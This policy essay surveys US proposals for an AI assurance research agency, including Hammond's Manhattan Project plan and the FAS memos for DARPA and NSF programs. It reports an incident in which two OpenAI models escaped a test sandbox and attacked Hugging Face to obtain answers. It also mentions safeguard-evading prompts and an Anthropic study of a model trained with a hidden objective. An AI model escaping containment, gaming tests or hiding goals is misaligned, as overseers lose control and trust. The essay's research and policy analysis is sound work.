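# Think-tank proposals for a United States AI assurance research agency

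## What an ARPA is and what AI assurance research covers

Several American policy organizations have proposed that the federal government fund research on making artificial intelligence (AI) systems understandable, reliable and secure, the way the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) funds military technology. Some want to create a new office for this work, others want to enlarge a testing center in the Commerce Department, and others want to add programs at DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine. In June 2026 the government started its own program, AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF developed together.

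### How the ARPA model works

The Eisenhower administration created DARPA, the original ARPA, in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite, so that no adversary's technology would surprise the United States again. In *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), an interview with the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office, recalled that the founding memo was about a page and a half long. The federal government has since set up agencies modeled on DARPA for energy, health and infrastructure, and "ARPA" has become the general word for them.

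The central figure in an ARPA is the program manager, a scientist or engineer who comes from a university, a company or another agency for a fixed term. At DARPA the term is typically under five years, according to DARPA's *Program Managers*. Managers bring the ideas, which the agency expects to be risky. The agency sometimes first funds a small exploratory project, called a "seedling", which DARPA says should move a concept from "disbelief" to "mere doubt".

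If the idea survives, the manager writes a program that sets out what the research should achieve, by when, and how success will be measured. A program in AI assurance might aim for a method that finds nine in ten of the flaws that testers have planted in an unfamiliar model. Outside teams then compete for the work. The manager picks several, often with rival approaches, and sets them milestones. In *Why Listening Matters for Moonshot Programs*, the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that helped launch the infrastructure ARPA, lists "stage-gated programs" among the features that have served these agencies well. Stage-gating means a team gets the next round of money only after it has met the last round's target. The manager can drop a team that misses its target, give its share of the money to a better one, or close the whole program.

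Even successful programs end, after three to five years on average, according to DARPA's *Our Research*. The agency then moves the money to other priorities and the people who ran the program typically leave, so someone else has to put the results into use. Turek's example was Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), a DARPA program that built defenses against attempts to fool AI systems. Some of the work involved researchers at Google. GARD released open-source tools, and DARPA passed some of them to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which could adapt them for military use. This arrangement is better suited to inventing tools than to maintaining them, which is a drawback for AI assurance because the systems it studies change with every new model.

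NSF, by contrast, usually invites proposals and funds the best of them, and researchers largely choose their own questions. Turek said DARPA is unlikely to spread seed money this way, even when it wants to create a new research community, and instead starts from a gap in military capability or understanding, turns it into specific problems, and pays people to solve them.

DARPA has a large budget and a small staff. According to the agency, Congress gave it $4.322 billion for fiscal year 2026, and the president has requested $5.039 billion for 2027, about 17 percent more. In 2016, DARPA reported that it had about 220 government employees, including nearly 100 program managers, who together oversaw about 250 programs. People outside the agency do the research. DARPA's fact sheet for fiscal year 2015, *Creating Breakthrough Technologies for National Security*, reported 2,000 contracts, grants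 and other agreements with outside performers.

### The legal powers behind it

An ordinary federal office could not easily work like this. Federal hiring is slow, pay is far below what industry offers AI researchers, and contracting rules are long enough to deter companies that do not already sell to the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency* credits Congress with giving DARPA flexible hiring and purchasing powers, which let it work with people and firms that might otherwise have stayed away.

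Special hiring authority lets the agency appoint technical experts for limited terms outside the normal civil-service process. Other Transaction Authority (OTA) lets some agencies sign research agreements without following most federal contracting rules, so the two sides can negotiate terms such as intellectual property from scratch. A start-up that might never bid for a standard contract because it has no government accounting department can sign such an agreement. Prize authority lets the agency announce a goal and pay whoever reaches it, up to $10 million in DARPA's case. This brings in inventors whom a grant reviewer would not have picked.

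Congress can write these powers into the charter of any new body, but the rest of the model is harder to legislate. The Congressional Research Service considers DARPA's flat organization, its managers' autonomy and its tolerance for failure just as important, and the agency has had more than sixty years to form those habits.

### What the research covers

AI assurance is research and testing that give justified confidence that an AI system will behave as intended and resist attack. For a self-driving car, it would provide the evidence that justifies a regulator in allowing the car on the road. Turek described the aim as "AI that we can bet our lives on". *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the term for the whole field. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the application site for AI Forge,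 uses it more narrowly, as one of four research areas. There it means checking results that exceed human expertise and justifying continued trust in a system as conditions change.

Interpretability research explains what happens inside an AI model in terms people can understand. Nobody writes the rules a modern model uses to produce its outputs. Training sets billions of numerical values instead, and an engineer could read all of them without learning why, for example, a self-driving car braked. Interpretability researchers look for the internal patterns that produced the braking. AI Forge asks whether this work can reveal a developing failure early enough for someone to act.

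AI control is research on keeping an AI system within the limits its operators set, even if it does not share their aims. In a self-driving car, that means a speed limiter and an emergency brake that work regardless of what the driving software computes. ARI gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a sealed test environment with no internet access. The models were being tested on their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to try to get the answers.

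Adversarial robustness is an AI system's ability to keep working correctly when someone tries to make it fail. The standard example, which Turek also used, is a sticker on a stop sign that causes a car's vision software to read the sign as a speed limit. A human driver would hardly notice the sticker. Language models have a similar weakness, since a carefully worded prompt can get past a chatbot's safeguards.

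The four areas have advanced unequally, and none has advanced far enough. ARI judges that interpretability techniques explain at best portions of a model's behavior, and that no defense reliably withstands attack. GARD had worked on the problem of defense, and Turek called its defenses state of the art in 2024, so a well-run ARPA program can advance a field without solving its central problem.

The research areas also differ in how well they fit the ARPA model, which needs milestones that can be scored. Robustness has an obvious measure, the share of attacks that succeed. It is harder to measure how well researchers understand an AI system, and if a program manager picks a poor measure, teams may improve their scores without improving their understanding.

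### The Commerce Department's center, and a change of names

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, houses the government's AI testing center. The center began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) announced that it would stay inside NIST. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though CAISI remains the more familiar name.

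NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the center's tasks. The center is industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research. It signs voluntary agreements with AI developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign systems, and in 2026 it evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It helps write guidelines and voluntary standards. The list does not include paying outside teams for research, so a proposal to make CAISI a research funder would give it a new kind of job as well as more money.

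"Super Intelligence" in the new name means artificial intelligence, not a machine cleverer than any human. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order that told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. The order defines SI as whatever US law already defines as AI, and it exempts existing rules, contracts and grants (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). Agencies have followed it unevenly. In December, both terms appeared on the same government web pages (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). NSF's *Super Intelligence* now describes the foundation as a major funder of "SI research".

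In September 2025 an executive order made "Department of War" a secondary title for the Department of Defense, DARPA's parent department, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Restores the United States Department of War* (2025). DARPA's own pages now use the new name. In July 2026 the House passed a defense bill that would put it into law, according to AP's *House votes for Department of War renaming as part of an annual defense bill* (2026).

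### Why public money

Every proposal for a public program relies on some version of the argument that companies will do too little of this research because they cannot keep the benefits to themselves. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive behavior in AI models costs $50 million to develop and would be worth $20 million to each of five competing laboratories. Together they would gain $100 million, but a laboratory that pays for the work alone and sees the method spread loses $30 million, while its rivals get the method free. So each waits for another to pay. Economists call this a market failure, and the usual remedy is for the government to fund the work.

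Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes problems that companies will solve on their own from three gaps in private research. Companies will fix a chatbot that gives bad customer service because customers complain. The first gap is basic research on how unexpected abilities arise in large models, which companies have much less reason to fund because it is expensive and earns little in the short term. The second is defending AI infrastructure against hostile states, which takes years of development that companies may put off without a clear sign that someone will buy the result. The third is preventing failures that emerge when many AI agents interact, where it may be unclear who is liable and therefore who has a reason to act.

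ARI adds that competition worsens the problem by drawing money and talent first to building more capable models, and that the research is so hard that even a company that wants to do it can fail. Philanthropies have tried to fill the gap, but ARI considers their efforts too small.

An obvious objection is that the leading laboratories already do much of this research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have teams working on it and publish many of their results, which conflicts with the simple view that laboratories act only in their own interest. They also control the models. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI built the two models, ran the test and announced what the models had done. An academic team with a federal grant could not have run that experiment unless the company gave it access. Kraprayoon concedes much of this, writing that critical expertise is now found more in universities,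 start-ups and leading AI companies than in government laboratories, and that companies would have to share computing power and access to frontier (most capable) models.

The reply refutes any claim that industry neglects assurance altogether, but it doesn't refute Kraprayoon's narrower claim. A laboratory can have good reasons to publish some safety research, such as reputation and recruitment, and still do less than would benefit everyone. The size of this shortfall is unknown, and neither Kraprayoon nor ARI estimates what the companies spend now or what would be enough. The case for public money is therefore logically sound but vague about the amount.

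A related worry is that federal grants would merely replace money companies would have spent anyway. ARI cites the National Institutes of Health, whose research funding increased the number of biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. This is somewhat reassuring, but a drug company can patent what it builds on public research and charge for it, and it is not obvious that an AI company could do the same with a better way of detecting deception.

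Access is the more serious issue for anyone designing an agency. Researchers can learn a lot from open-weight models, which anyone can download and examine, but some failures may show up only in the strongest closed systems. A funder with a large budget but no access to those systems would be paying researchers to study substitutes. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium in which companies lend models and computing power and get early use of the results. CAISI already has voluntary agreements with developers, which is one reason it keeps appearing in plans for a research program that it does not fund.

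### Three ways to set it up, and what each needs from Congress

Congress authorizes and funds a program through separate laws. An authorization permits the program and may name a sum for it. An appropriation, normally passed each year, provides the money. An authorization does not guarantee an appropriation, and a new agency takes time to build even when it has both. Congress authorized the infrastructure ARPA in 2021, and the agency announced its first two projects in June 2025.

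A new agency would require the most action from Congress. Congress would have to pass a statute to establish it on a lasting basis and grant it hiring, contracting and prize powers, then give it its own appropriation every year. The agency would have a director responsible for this one subject and a budget that no larger organization could quietly spend on something else. A short memo was enough to found DARPA because the agency was created inside a department that already had money and broad authority for military research. A civilian AI agency would have no such parent department unless Congress or the president chose one.

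Two or more departments can also create an office by agreement. They sign a memorandum, lend staff, and pay for the work out of their existing budgets. This needs no new law as long as each department spends its money on purposes Congress has approved. The office can use the powers of the departments that created it, but it gains no others. For example, a defense partner with OTA could sign the research agreements while a Commerce partner handled relations with industry. Later secretaries can cancel the agreement unless Congress writes the office into law.

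The third form, a program line, is a funded research program inside an existing agency, and it needs the least to start. Kraprayoon holds that agencies could begin assurance research on a smaller scale with their existing powers and money moved from other AI work, though they would need dedicated funding to reach the full aim. A program line still depends on congressional committees. DARPA answers to the Armed Services Committees for authorization and gets its money through the defense appropriations bill, while NSF and NIST are funded through the commerce, justice and science bill. A program shared by DARPA and NSF can therefore lose half its budget through cuts in only one of the bills. A program line is also the easiest of the three forms to end, because the agency can move the money elsewhere without a new law, as DARPA does every few years by design.

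## The Foundation for American Innovation: a Manhattan Project for AI safety

The most far-reaching proposal for federal work on AI safety is also one of the earliest. In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a new Manhattan Project, after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. Hammond is an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a center-right think tank in Washington. He set out the details a week later in the foundation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). He wanted the government to compel the leading AI companies to take part in a joint venture.

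### What Hammond expected in 2023

Hammond argued that there was too little time for the usual federal process of interagency talks and public comment. In two years, forecasters on the site Metaculus had moved their expected date for a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI) from around 2040 to 2026. Such a system would be about as capable as a typical college graduate on most tasks.

He also thought the government could easily outspend the industry. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at no more than $200 million and the cost of the Manhattan Project at $24 billion in current dollars. He wrote that for "several billion dollars" the government could train models well beyond anything a company could build at a profit, and so learn years in advance what such models could do.

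Interpretability research was at an early stage. OpenAI had just used GPT-4 to write explanations for the neurons, or basic computing units, of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Only about 1,000 of the 307,200 explanations each accounted for most of its neuron's behavior. Hammond pointed out that this method needs a stronger model to explain a weaker one, and that nobody would hold back GPT-6 until GPT-8 could be used to examine it.

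The expectation of fast progress has held up, as the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed, but the assumption about money has not. In early 2024, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the US government's largest public training run as small compared with industry's. That run was a test of a trillion-parameter model on about 3,000 chips at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The Las Vegas Review-Journal commentary *How Trump can make AI safe* put 2024 spending on AI model training at $200 billion. That figure presumably includes data centers, but it is still about eight times the cost of the Manhattan Project.

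### Five functions

Hammond's project would start with coordination. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would disclose their plans to the government in confidence and agree on common safety rules, which would ease the pressure on each of them to race the others. They would sort research into three tiers, modeled on the safety levels of biology laboratories:

- **Green** covered nearly all the commercial work of 2023. Companies would carry on as before.
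- **Orange** began with models slightly more powerful than GPT-4. Companies would disclose their plans, accept safety tests and outside audits, and keep the model's weights (the numerical values set in training) private.
- **Red** covered training runs so large that the government would permit them only in its own secure data centers.

The disclosure rules would apply to every AI company under US jurisdiction. Hammond expected to move the boundaries as training methods improved. This would have been necessary, because a line just above GPT-4 would put every leading commercial model today in the orange or red category.

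The second function was to build those data centers, using the companies' expertise. The most secure would have no connection to outside networks, so that a model could not escape onto the internet. Researchers there would test models at their limits to see whether they became deceptive or sought power. They would also train some models to misbehave on purpose, an experiment that Hammond considered too risky for a private company.

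Third, the project would compel the companies to work together on safety and alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its designers intend). Any model that posed a safety risk would have to be trained and tested in the secure facilities.

The fourth function was to give academics and other outside scientists testbeds where they could study the internal workings of large models. Few researchers had unrestricted access to such models, and fewer still had the computing power for extensive tests. Hammond expected most of the new data centers to serve mainly as a "jobs program" for interpretability, because that research was labor-intensive.

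Finally, the project would run a cloud computing platform on which federal agencies could train their own models. This would keep sensitive data on government hardware and, Hammond hoped, check corporate power. Of the project's five parts, the platform has the least to do with assurance.

### Host, legal basis and budget

Hammond's first choice to oversee the data centers was the Department of Energy's Artificial Intelligence and Technology Office. For the joint venture as a whole, he suggested the same department or another civilian agency such as NIST, which had not yet opened its AI testing center. By late 2023 he was giving the Defense Department a role, and in *AGI and Institutional Disruption*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he spoke of the security benefits of bringing the work in-house there.

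He wrote that company leaders should be "compelled to cooperate" but named no law that would compel them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) discusses one possible law, the Defense Production Act, which lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defense and control the distribution of essential supplies. A government that used the Act to take over the supply of computing power could in effect ban large training runs everywhere else. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that lawyers and officials would contest this use, particularly if Congress or the courts had not approved it.

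The federal government came closest to the orange tier with President Biden's executive order of October 2023. It required developers to report plans for very large training runs and to share the results of their safety tests, but it did not specify which tests to run. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

The proposal does not include a budget. Hammond roughly estimated that the training runs would cost "several billion dollars", but he gave no figures for staff, buildings or research grants.

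The wartime project is a poor guide to the cost. Planners first estimated about $148 million, but the final bill was nearly fifteen times as much, $2.2 billion in the money of the time, according to the Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. In its peak year the project took 0.4 percent of US economic output, which would be about $120 billion in today's economy of roughly $30 trillion.

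### How it departs from the ARPA model

An ARPA divides its contracts among competing outside teams, and companies can choose whether to apply. Under Hammond's proposal, companies would be required to take part, working to a shared plan under government officials and partly in government buildings.

Under Hammond's approach, the government could compel access to the strongest closed models, whereas an ARPA can only negotiate for it. The drawback is that a single group of officials would decide which ideas to try on the most powerful systems. If they chose the wrong ones, there might be no rival team with the means to show it. Even the Manhattan Project hedged against this risk, producing both enriched uranium and plutonium because its leaders did not know which route would work.

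Hammond's plan allowed for the ARPA model in its research funding. He wrote that the money could fund DARPA-style projects and competitions, or Focused Research Organizations, which are temporary teams that each work on one well-defined technical problem. Independent groups such as Redwood Research would help set the priorities or even run the project. The government could do all of this without compelling anyone.

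### Does the analogy hold?

The Congressional Research Service wrote its comparison because politicians kept calling for a Manhattan Project for energy. It found two differences that limit the analogy, and both also apply to AI assurance.

One difference between the Manhattan Project and AI assurance is the goal. The Manhattan Project had to produce a bomb, and a single test in July 1945 showed that it had. Energy research had several goals that sometimes conflicted. AI assurance fits the comparison even less well, because a model can pass every test and still fail in a situation nobody thought to try, and its successor has to be tested again. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023), which appeared three days after Hammond's detailed plan and made a similar appeal, conceded that building AI is more like growing a living thing than assembling a weapon.

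The other difference is that the government paid for the bomb and was its only user. Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* cites a 2010 paper by American and British researchers, who noted that neither the Manhattan Project nor the Apollo program needed large numbers of people and firms to adopt what it made. Assurance methods are of little use unless AI companies adopt them, and the companies may not want to. Hammond himself observed that they were not rushing to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that would be easier to interpret but perform worse. A government laboratory could build such a model, but the companies would have the same reason not to copy it.

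Hammond meant the analogy more narrowly. When the podcast interviewer, Gus Docker, asked why he had not chosen the Apollo program, which produced no weapon, Hammond replied that both projects came from a time when the government gave capable people a goal and left them to reach it. He preferred the Manhattan Project because some of the experiments he had in mind were dangerous. His point about that era is a fair argument for giving managers more freedom, but DARPA already does that without putting all the work in one place.

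The comparison works reasonably well for the secure data centers and government cloud, where the government is the customer and can specify what it wants. But it works badly for interpretability and alignment, the main things an assurance research agency would fund.

### Objections and replies

The most obvious danger is that a safety project would speed up the technology it was supposed to make safe. Hammond wanted the government to build models "far more powerful than what is currently economical", including some it had reason to believe were dangerous. He accepted that one of them might turn out to be a superintelligence, but argued that it would be better to find out under controlled conditions, where researchers might detect hostile behavior as it happened. If alignment proved as hard as the pessimists feared, he thought, either humanity was doomed anyway or the project would supply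 hard evidence for shutting AI development down. He left out a third possibility, that alignment is solvable but slow. In that case, a project that brings dangerous models forward by several years uses up the time needed to solve it.

Docker raised a related worry, that a dangerous model might escape from the laboratory built to study it. Hammond replied that an AI model, unlike a virus, cannot infect the staff, and that companies were already doing risky research with less isolation. The OpenAI incident of July 2026 gives some support to both views. It showed that a company's test environment can leak, which is a reason to move such tests somewhere more secure, but also that models can get through barriers their developers trusted.

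Secrecy is another concern. During the original Manhattan Project, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking about the work, and in 1944 congressional leaders gave it what amounted to a blank check while knowing almost nothing about it. Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI*, a reply to the Energy Department's call for a Manhattan Project to win the AI race, treats the wartime program as a warning about science in the service of state power.

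Hammond defends secrecy on the grounds that the companies' security is weak and that foreign spies may already be inside them. Only some of his proposed data centers would be top secret. He promises very strict oversight of the riskiest experiments but does not say who would carry it out. Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether to centralize AI development, offers a more detailed design. A board of technical experts would have legal power to block the training of new models, staff would have a protected way to dissent, and work would stop at thresholds set in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that a centralized project without enough caution could harm national security more than leaving development with the companies would.

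Critics also object to giving the government so much power. The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* opposes full public ownership as well as softer arrangements such as government shareholdings. Hammond worried more about private power. He thought the first company to build AGI might gain almost unlimited market power, and he saw a joint venture as the way to prevent this. The companies would keep their commercial businesses, and the project would take over only the most dangerous research. But the three partners would also be allowed to coordinate with one another and cleared for work that their competitors could not do, which could increase their market power.

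The project would also be hard to staff. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, argues that plans for government-owned AI systems ignore how hard it is for the government to hire and keep people whose skills industry also wants. Compelling companies to cooperate would not fix this, because engineers could still resign from a company that the government had ordered to take a contract.

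### From safety to a race, and Hammond's later views

Others soon used the phrase for efforts to build AGI rather than to make AI safe. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of the 2024 series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that the government would eventually be drawn into building AGI, much as it had been drawn into building the atomic bomb. Later that year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to get to AGI first.

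Nolan (2025) reported in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'* that Schmidt and two co-authors had warned in March 2025 that this approach could backfire. They were criticizing the race for superintelligence, not Hammond's plan. Still, a foreign government watching a secret American site train the world's most powerful models would have little way of knowing that the purpose was safety.

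Hammond has distanced himself from the idea of a Manhattan Project to win the race to build AI. On *The Narrow Path*, a 2025 podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, he reminded the hosts that his essay had been about AI safety, and said that a secret federal site for building AI would be dangerous and slower than the companies. This is hard to reconcile with his 2023 plan, in which federal sites, some of them top secret, would train models that the companies could not yet afford. His objection about speed would apply to those sites too, even though their purpose was safety.

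He had also changed his mind about some technical problems. He now thought models had become easier to align in some respects, and that engineers could get the behavior they wanted without fully understanding how a model works inside. If so, the case for a crash program in interpretability is weaker than it was in 2023. He still wanted stricter oversight of AI laboratories, safety standards for AGI, export controls, and faster approval of energy projects.

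In June 2026 he told Fast Company that outright government ownership of AI companies was going nowhere and would probably damage them, Ufberg reports in *What AI nationalization could really look like*. He expected the government to influence them through purchasing rules and military contracts instead. These remarks do not formally retract the 2023 proposal, which would have left the companies in private hands, but he no longer appears to be promoting it.

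Hammond now directs AI policy work at the Foundation for American Innovation. Drayson's *Updates from the AI Team* describes efforts to win more money for CAISI and to limit surveillance and concentrations of power. In its *Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), the foundation supports voluntary testing of new models before release and opposes mandatory licensing. It welcomes an executive order under which developers may show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and reports that CAISI now has testing agreements with all five leading American laboratories. Dean Ball, the fellow who argued most prominently for this approach, has since taken a job at OpenAI but remains a non-resident fellow at the foundation.

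The foundation has also recommended $100 million for CAISI, and a draft House bill has adopted that figure. The money would pay for a larger testing center, but neither of the foundation's 2026 updates proposes a federal program to fund outside research on interpretability or control. The foundation's position has changed most on compulsion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Quarterly Update Q1 2026* (2026) describes a legal brief the foundation filed in support of Anthropic against the Pentagon, arguing that the government owes a company a fair process before excluding it from federal contracts on national security grounds.

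## The Federation of American Scientists: research lines at DARPA and NSF

On June 10, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists published two memos whose proposals, unlike Hammond's plan, depend on neither compulsion nor new federal sites. They would create no agency, and companies would take part voluntarily. In one memo, Kraprayoon proposes a research consortium led jointly by DARPA and NSF. The other, *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, calls for both research funders and government buyers to favor interpretability.

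Each memo ends with a note that it was written by a fellow in the federation's AI safety policy program, a part-time, six-month program that, according to the note, "supports individuals in advancing their policy ideas into practice". The proposals are therefore the fellows' own, and neither memo states the federation's official position. The federation presumably thinks the ideas deserve a hearing, since it chose the fellows and published their work. The program has since become very competitive. More than 3,700 people applied to the 2026 round, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*.

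### What Kraprayoon would fund

Kraprayoon's three research priorities match the three gaps in private research. To address the unexpected abilities of large models, Kraprayoon calls for a science of scaling, which would explain how abilities change with a model's size, and better tests for dangerous abilities such as deception, hacking and help with weapons of mass destruction.

Another priority is the security of AI hardware. A thief who copies a model's weights has the whole model and can bypass the safeguards its developer put around it. The research would cover tighter access controls, supply chain checks, and confidential computing, which shields data even from the operator of the machine processing it.

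The remaining priority is AI agents, systems that act on their own over many steps. Large numbers of agents could coordinate without people seeing it, or one agent's mistake could spread to others. Kraprayoon suggests that DARPA's Information Innovation Office design protocols and environments for agents to interact safely. Researchers would also have to learn to measure basic properties of agents, such as how they respond to vague goals.

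This agenda is broader than AI assurance usually is, since protecting a data center from spies is largely conventional security. It does not name interpretability, although work on how models learn and reason would overlap with it. Kraprayoon expects the list to change and asks NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to publish an annual survey of progress and current priorities.

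### The consortium

The proposal's main mechanism is an AI Assurance and Security R&D Consortium of government agencies, AI companies and universities. DARPA and NSF would lead it jointly and use other transaction authority (OTA) to sign agreements with members. A year later, the government started AI Forge, which resembles the proposed consortium.

Companies would contribute access to their models and computing credits. In return, government-funded researchers would work on problems the companies face in deploying AI, and the companies would see the results early. The companies would share rights to the intellectual property and could use it commercially without restriction, while the government could make unlimited use of it for its own purposes. If the parties could not agree on a consortium, Kraprayoon suggests a patent pool, in which a company gets access to all the pooled patents by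 signing a single agreement.

Sharing costs is a sensible solution when each laboratory is waiting for another to pay. In the earlier example, a method costs $50 million and is worth $20 million to each of five laboratories. If they split the cost equally, each pays $10 million for a net gain of $10 million. A federal contribution would increase that gain.

The inducements for companies to join conflict with the purpose of the public money, which is to fund research that companies neglect. Companies would join partly to get help with deployment, which they already have a reason to work on. A consortium that depends on their models and computing time will find it hard to refuse their requests. DARPA and NSF could protect the neglected research by fixing the topics before companies join, or by reserving part of the budget for work that no member has asked for.

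Much also depends on how much access companies give the consortium. Anyone who can send prompts to a model can test its behavior, but studying its internal workings requires the weights or something close to them. In an experiment they reported in March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what it was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. If companies gave the consortium only an ordinary customer's access, it would have the same kind of access as the fourth team. Four teams are too few to support a firm conclusion, however, and the training data may have helped as much as the weights.

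Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, argue that American companies block the access that interpretability research needs, and that the United States lags behind foreign competitors as a result. They point to the National Deep Inference Fabric, which lets researchers examine a model's internal computations remotely. A company could in principle offer something similar for a closed model, letting outsiders study the weights without being able to copy them. This would suit the consortium better than giving the weights to dozens of universities, particularly since preventing weight theft is one of Kraprayoon's aims.

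### Matching the money to the research

Kraprayoon would choose the funding tool according to how mature a technology is. For early ideas, NSF already has two kinds of fast grant, EAGER for exploratory work and RAPID for urgent work. Kraprayoon notes that more than 10 percent of projects under SGER, an earlier NSF program of this type, produced "transformative research results." That is a high rate for small grants on untested ideas, though it depends heavily on who decides what counts as transformative.

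Riskier and more ambitious programs with a national security use would go to DARPA or IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies. These programs would follow the usual ARPA model.

Some problems are closer to engineering. Kraprayoon's example is a secure environment for a cluster of chips large enough to train a major model. Researchers can write down in advance what such a system must do, so the government could set up a focused research organization to build it. The government could also make an advance market commitment, a promise to buy a product that meets a stated specification. This would give long-term security research the customer Kraprayoon thinks it lacks.

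Prizes could supplement any of these. Kraprayoon also suggests that foundations linked to federal agencies, such as the Department of Energy's, set up funds that combine public and private money for basic research.

Using several funding methods suits AI assurance better than using only one, because the field contains both basic science and nearly finished engineering. But it also divides responsibility. A fast grant at NSF, a program at DARPA and a purchase commitment at a third agency would have different managers and budgets, and the annual survey of priorities could inform those managers' decisions but not bind them. A dedicated agency would at least have one director accountable for all of the work.

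### The fellowship and its cost

Kraprayoon proposes an AI Frontier Science Fellowship at NSF to supply staff for the small, fast grants. Some fellows would be doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, who would receive financial support, computing power and periods of work at government laboratories. Others would serve fixed terms as program managers and award the grants. Those who did this well could move on to full program manager jobs at NSF or DARPA.

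The fellowship would therefore bring a small part of the ARPA model into NSF, because young researchers would choose projects instead of the reviewers NSF normally relies on. It would cost about $40 million a year, including the grants. NSF could begin with a pilot of $5 million to $10 million under its existing powers, drawing for example on its Graduate Research Fellowship Program. Kraprayoon would still like Congress to authorize and fund the fellowship by name, so that it could continue after a change of staff.

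Kraprayoon says agencies could fund the rest of the plan by moving 5 to 10 percent of their current AI research funds to security and assurance. The dollar amount depends on the total used as the base. The latest official figures are in NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), an annual report to Congress from the program that coordinates federal computing research. In fiscal year 2025, agencies had an estimated $2.36 billion for research mainly about AI and another $1.83 billion for the AI portion of other computing research. The total of $4.19 billion includes defense.

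| Base | AI research funds | 5 percent | 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agencies, 2025 estimate | $4,191 million | $210 million | $419 million |
| All agencies, 2026 request | $2,823 million | $141 million | $282 million |
| DARPA and NSF only, 2025 estimate | $1,214 million | $61 million | $121 million |
| DARPA and NSF only, 2026 request | $759 million | $38 million | $76 million |

The 2025 figures are probably the better guide. The president asked for much less in 2026, but Congress largely preserved research funding that year, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*.

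Even so, $210 million to $419 million probably overstates what the consortium could get. The National Institutes of Health hold about 30 percent of the total, and roughly three-quarters of their share goes to programs whose main subject is not AI, such as the analysis of large medical datasets. Those programs seem unlikely to give up a tenth of their AI money to study rogue agents. If only the consortium's two leaders contributed, they would raise $61 million to $121 million, which would leave $21 million to $81 million after paying for the fellowship.

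It is also unclear whether an extra $100 million would double federal spending on assurance or barely change it. NITRD lists interpretability, controllability and defense against attacks among the topics agencies already fund, but gives no figure for them. The think tank SCSP (2024) complained that the government has no standard, timely way of reporting what it spends on AI research. It put nondefense spending at the time at roughly $3 billion a year, against a target of $32 billion that the National Security Commission on AI had set three years earlier. The commission wanted a much larger budget, whereas Kraprayoon's percentage would come out of the existing one, so whoever now receives the money will object.

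### From a strategic plan to an appropriation

New money has to come through the annual budget. The interpretability memo's author sets out the route step by step:

1. The National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates research across agencies, names interpretability a "strategic priority" in the National AI R&D Strategic Plan. The plan covers three to five years.
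2. The Office of Management and Budget, the president's budget office, tells agencies in a memorandum to align their budgets with the plan.
3. DARPA, NSF and other agencies write budget requests that follow the memorandum.
4. Congress reviews the requests and appropriates money.
5. The agencies spend it on grants, prizes, purchase commitments and other incentives.

Starting with the federal research plan made sense because the government was then rewriting it. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* records a public comment period from April 29 to May 29, 2025, and the memo appeared 12 days after it closed. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, which the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported called for the future research plan to prioritize advances in interpretability, control and robustness. As of December 2026, the new research plan does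 not appear to have come out.

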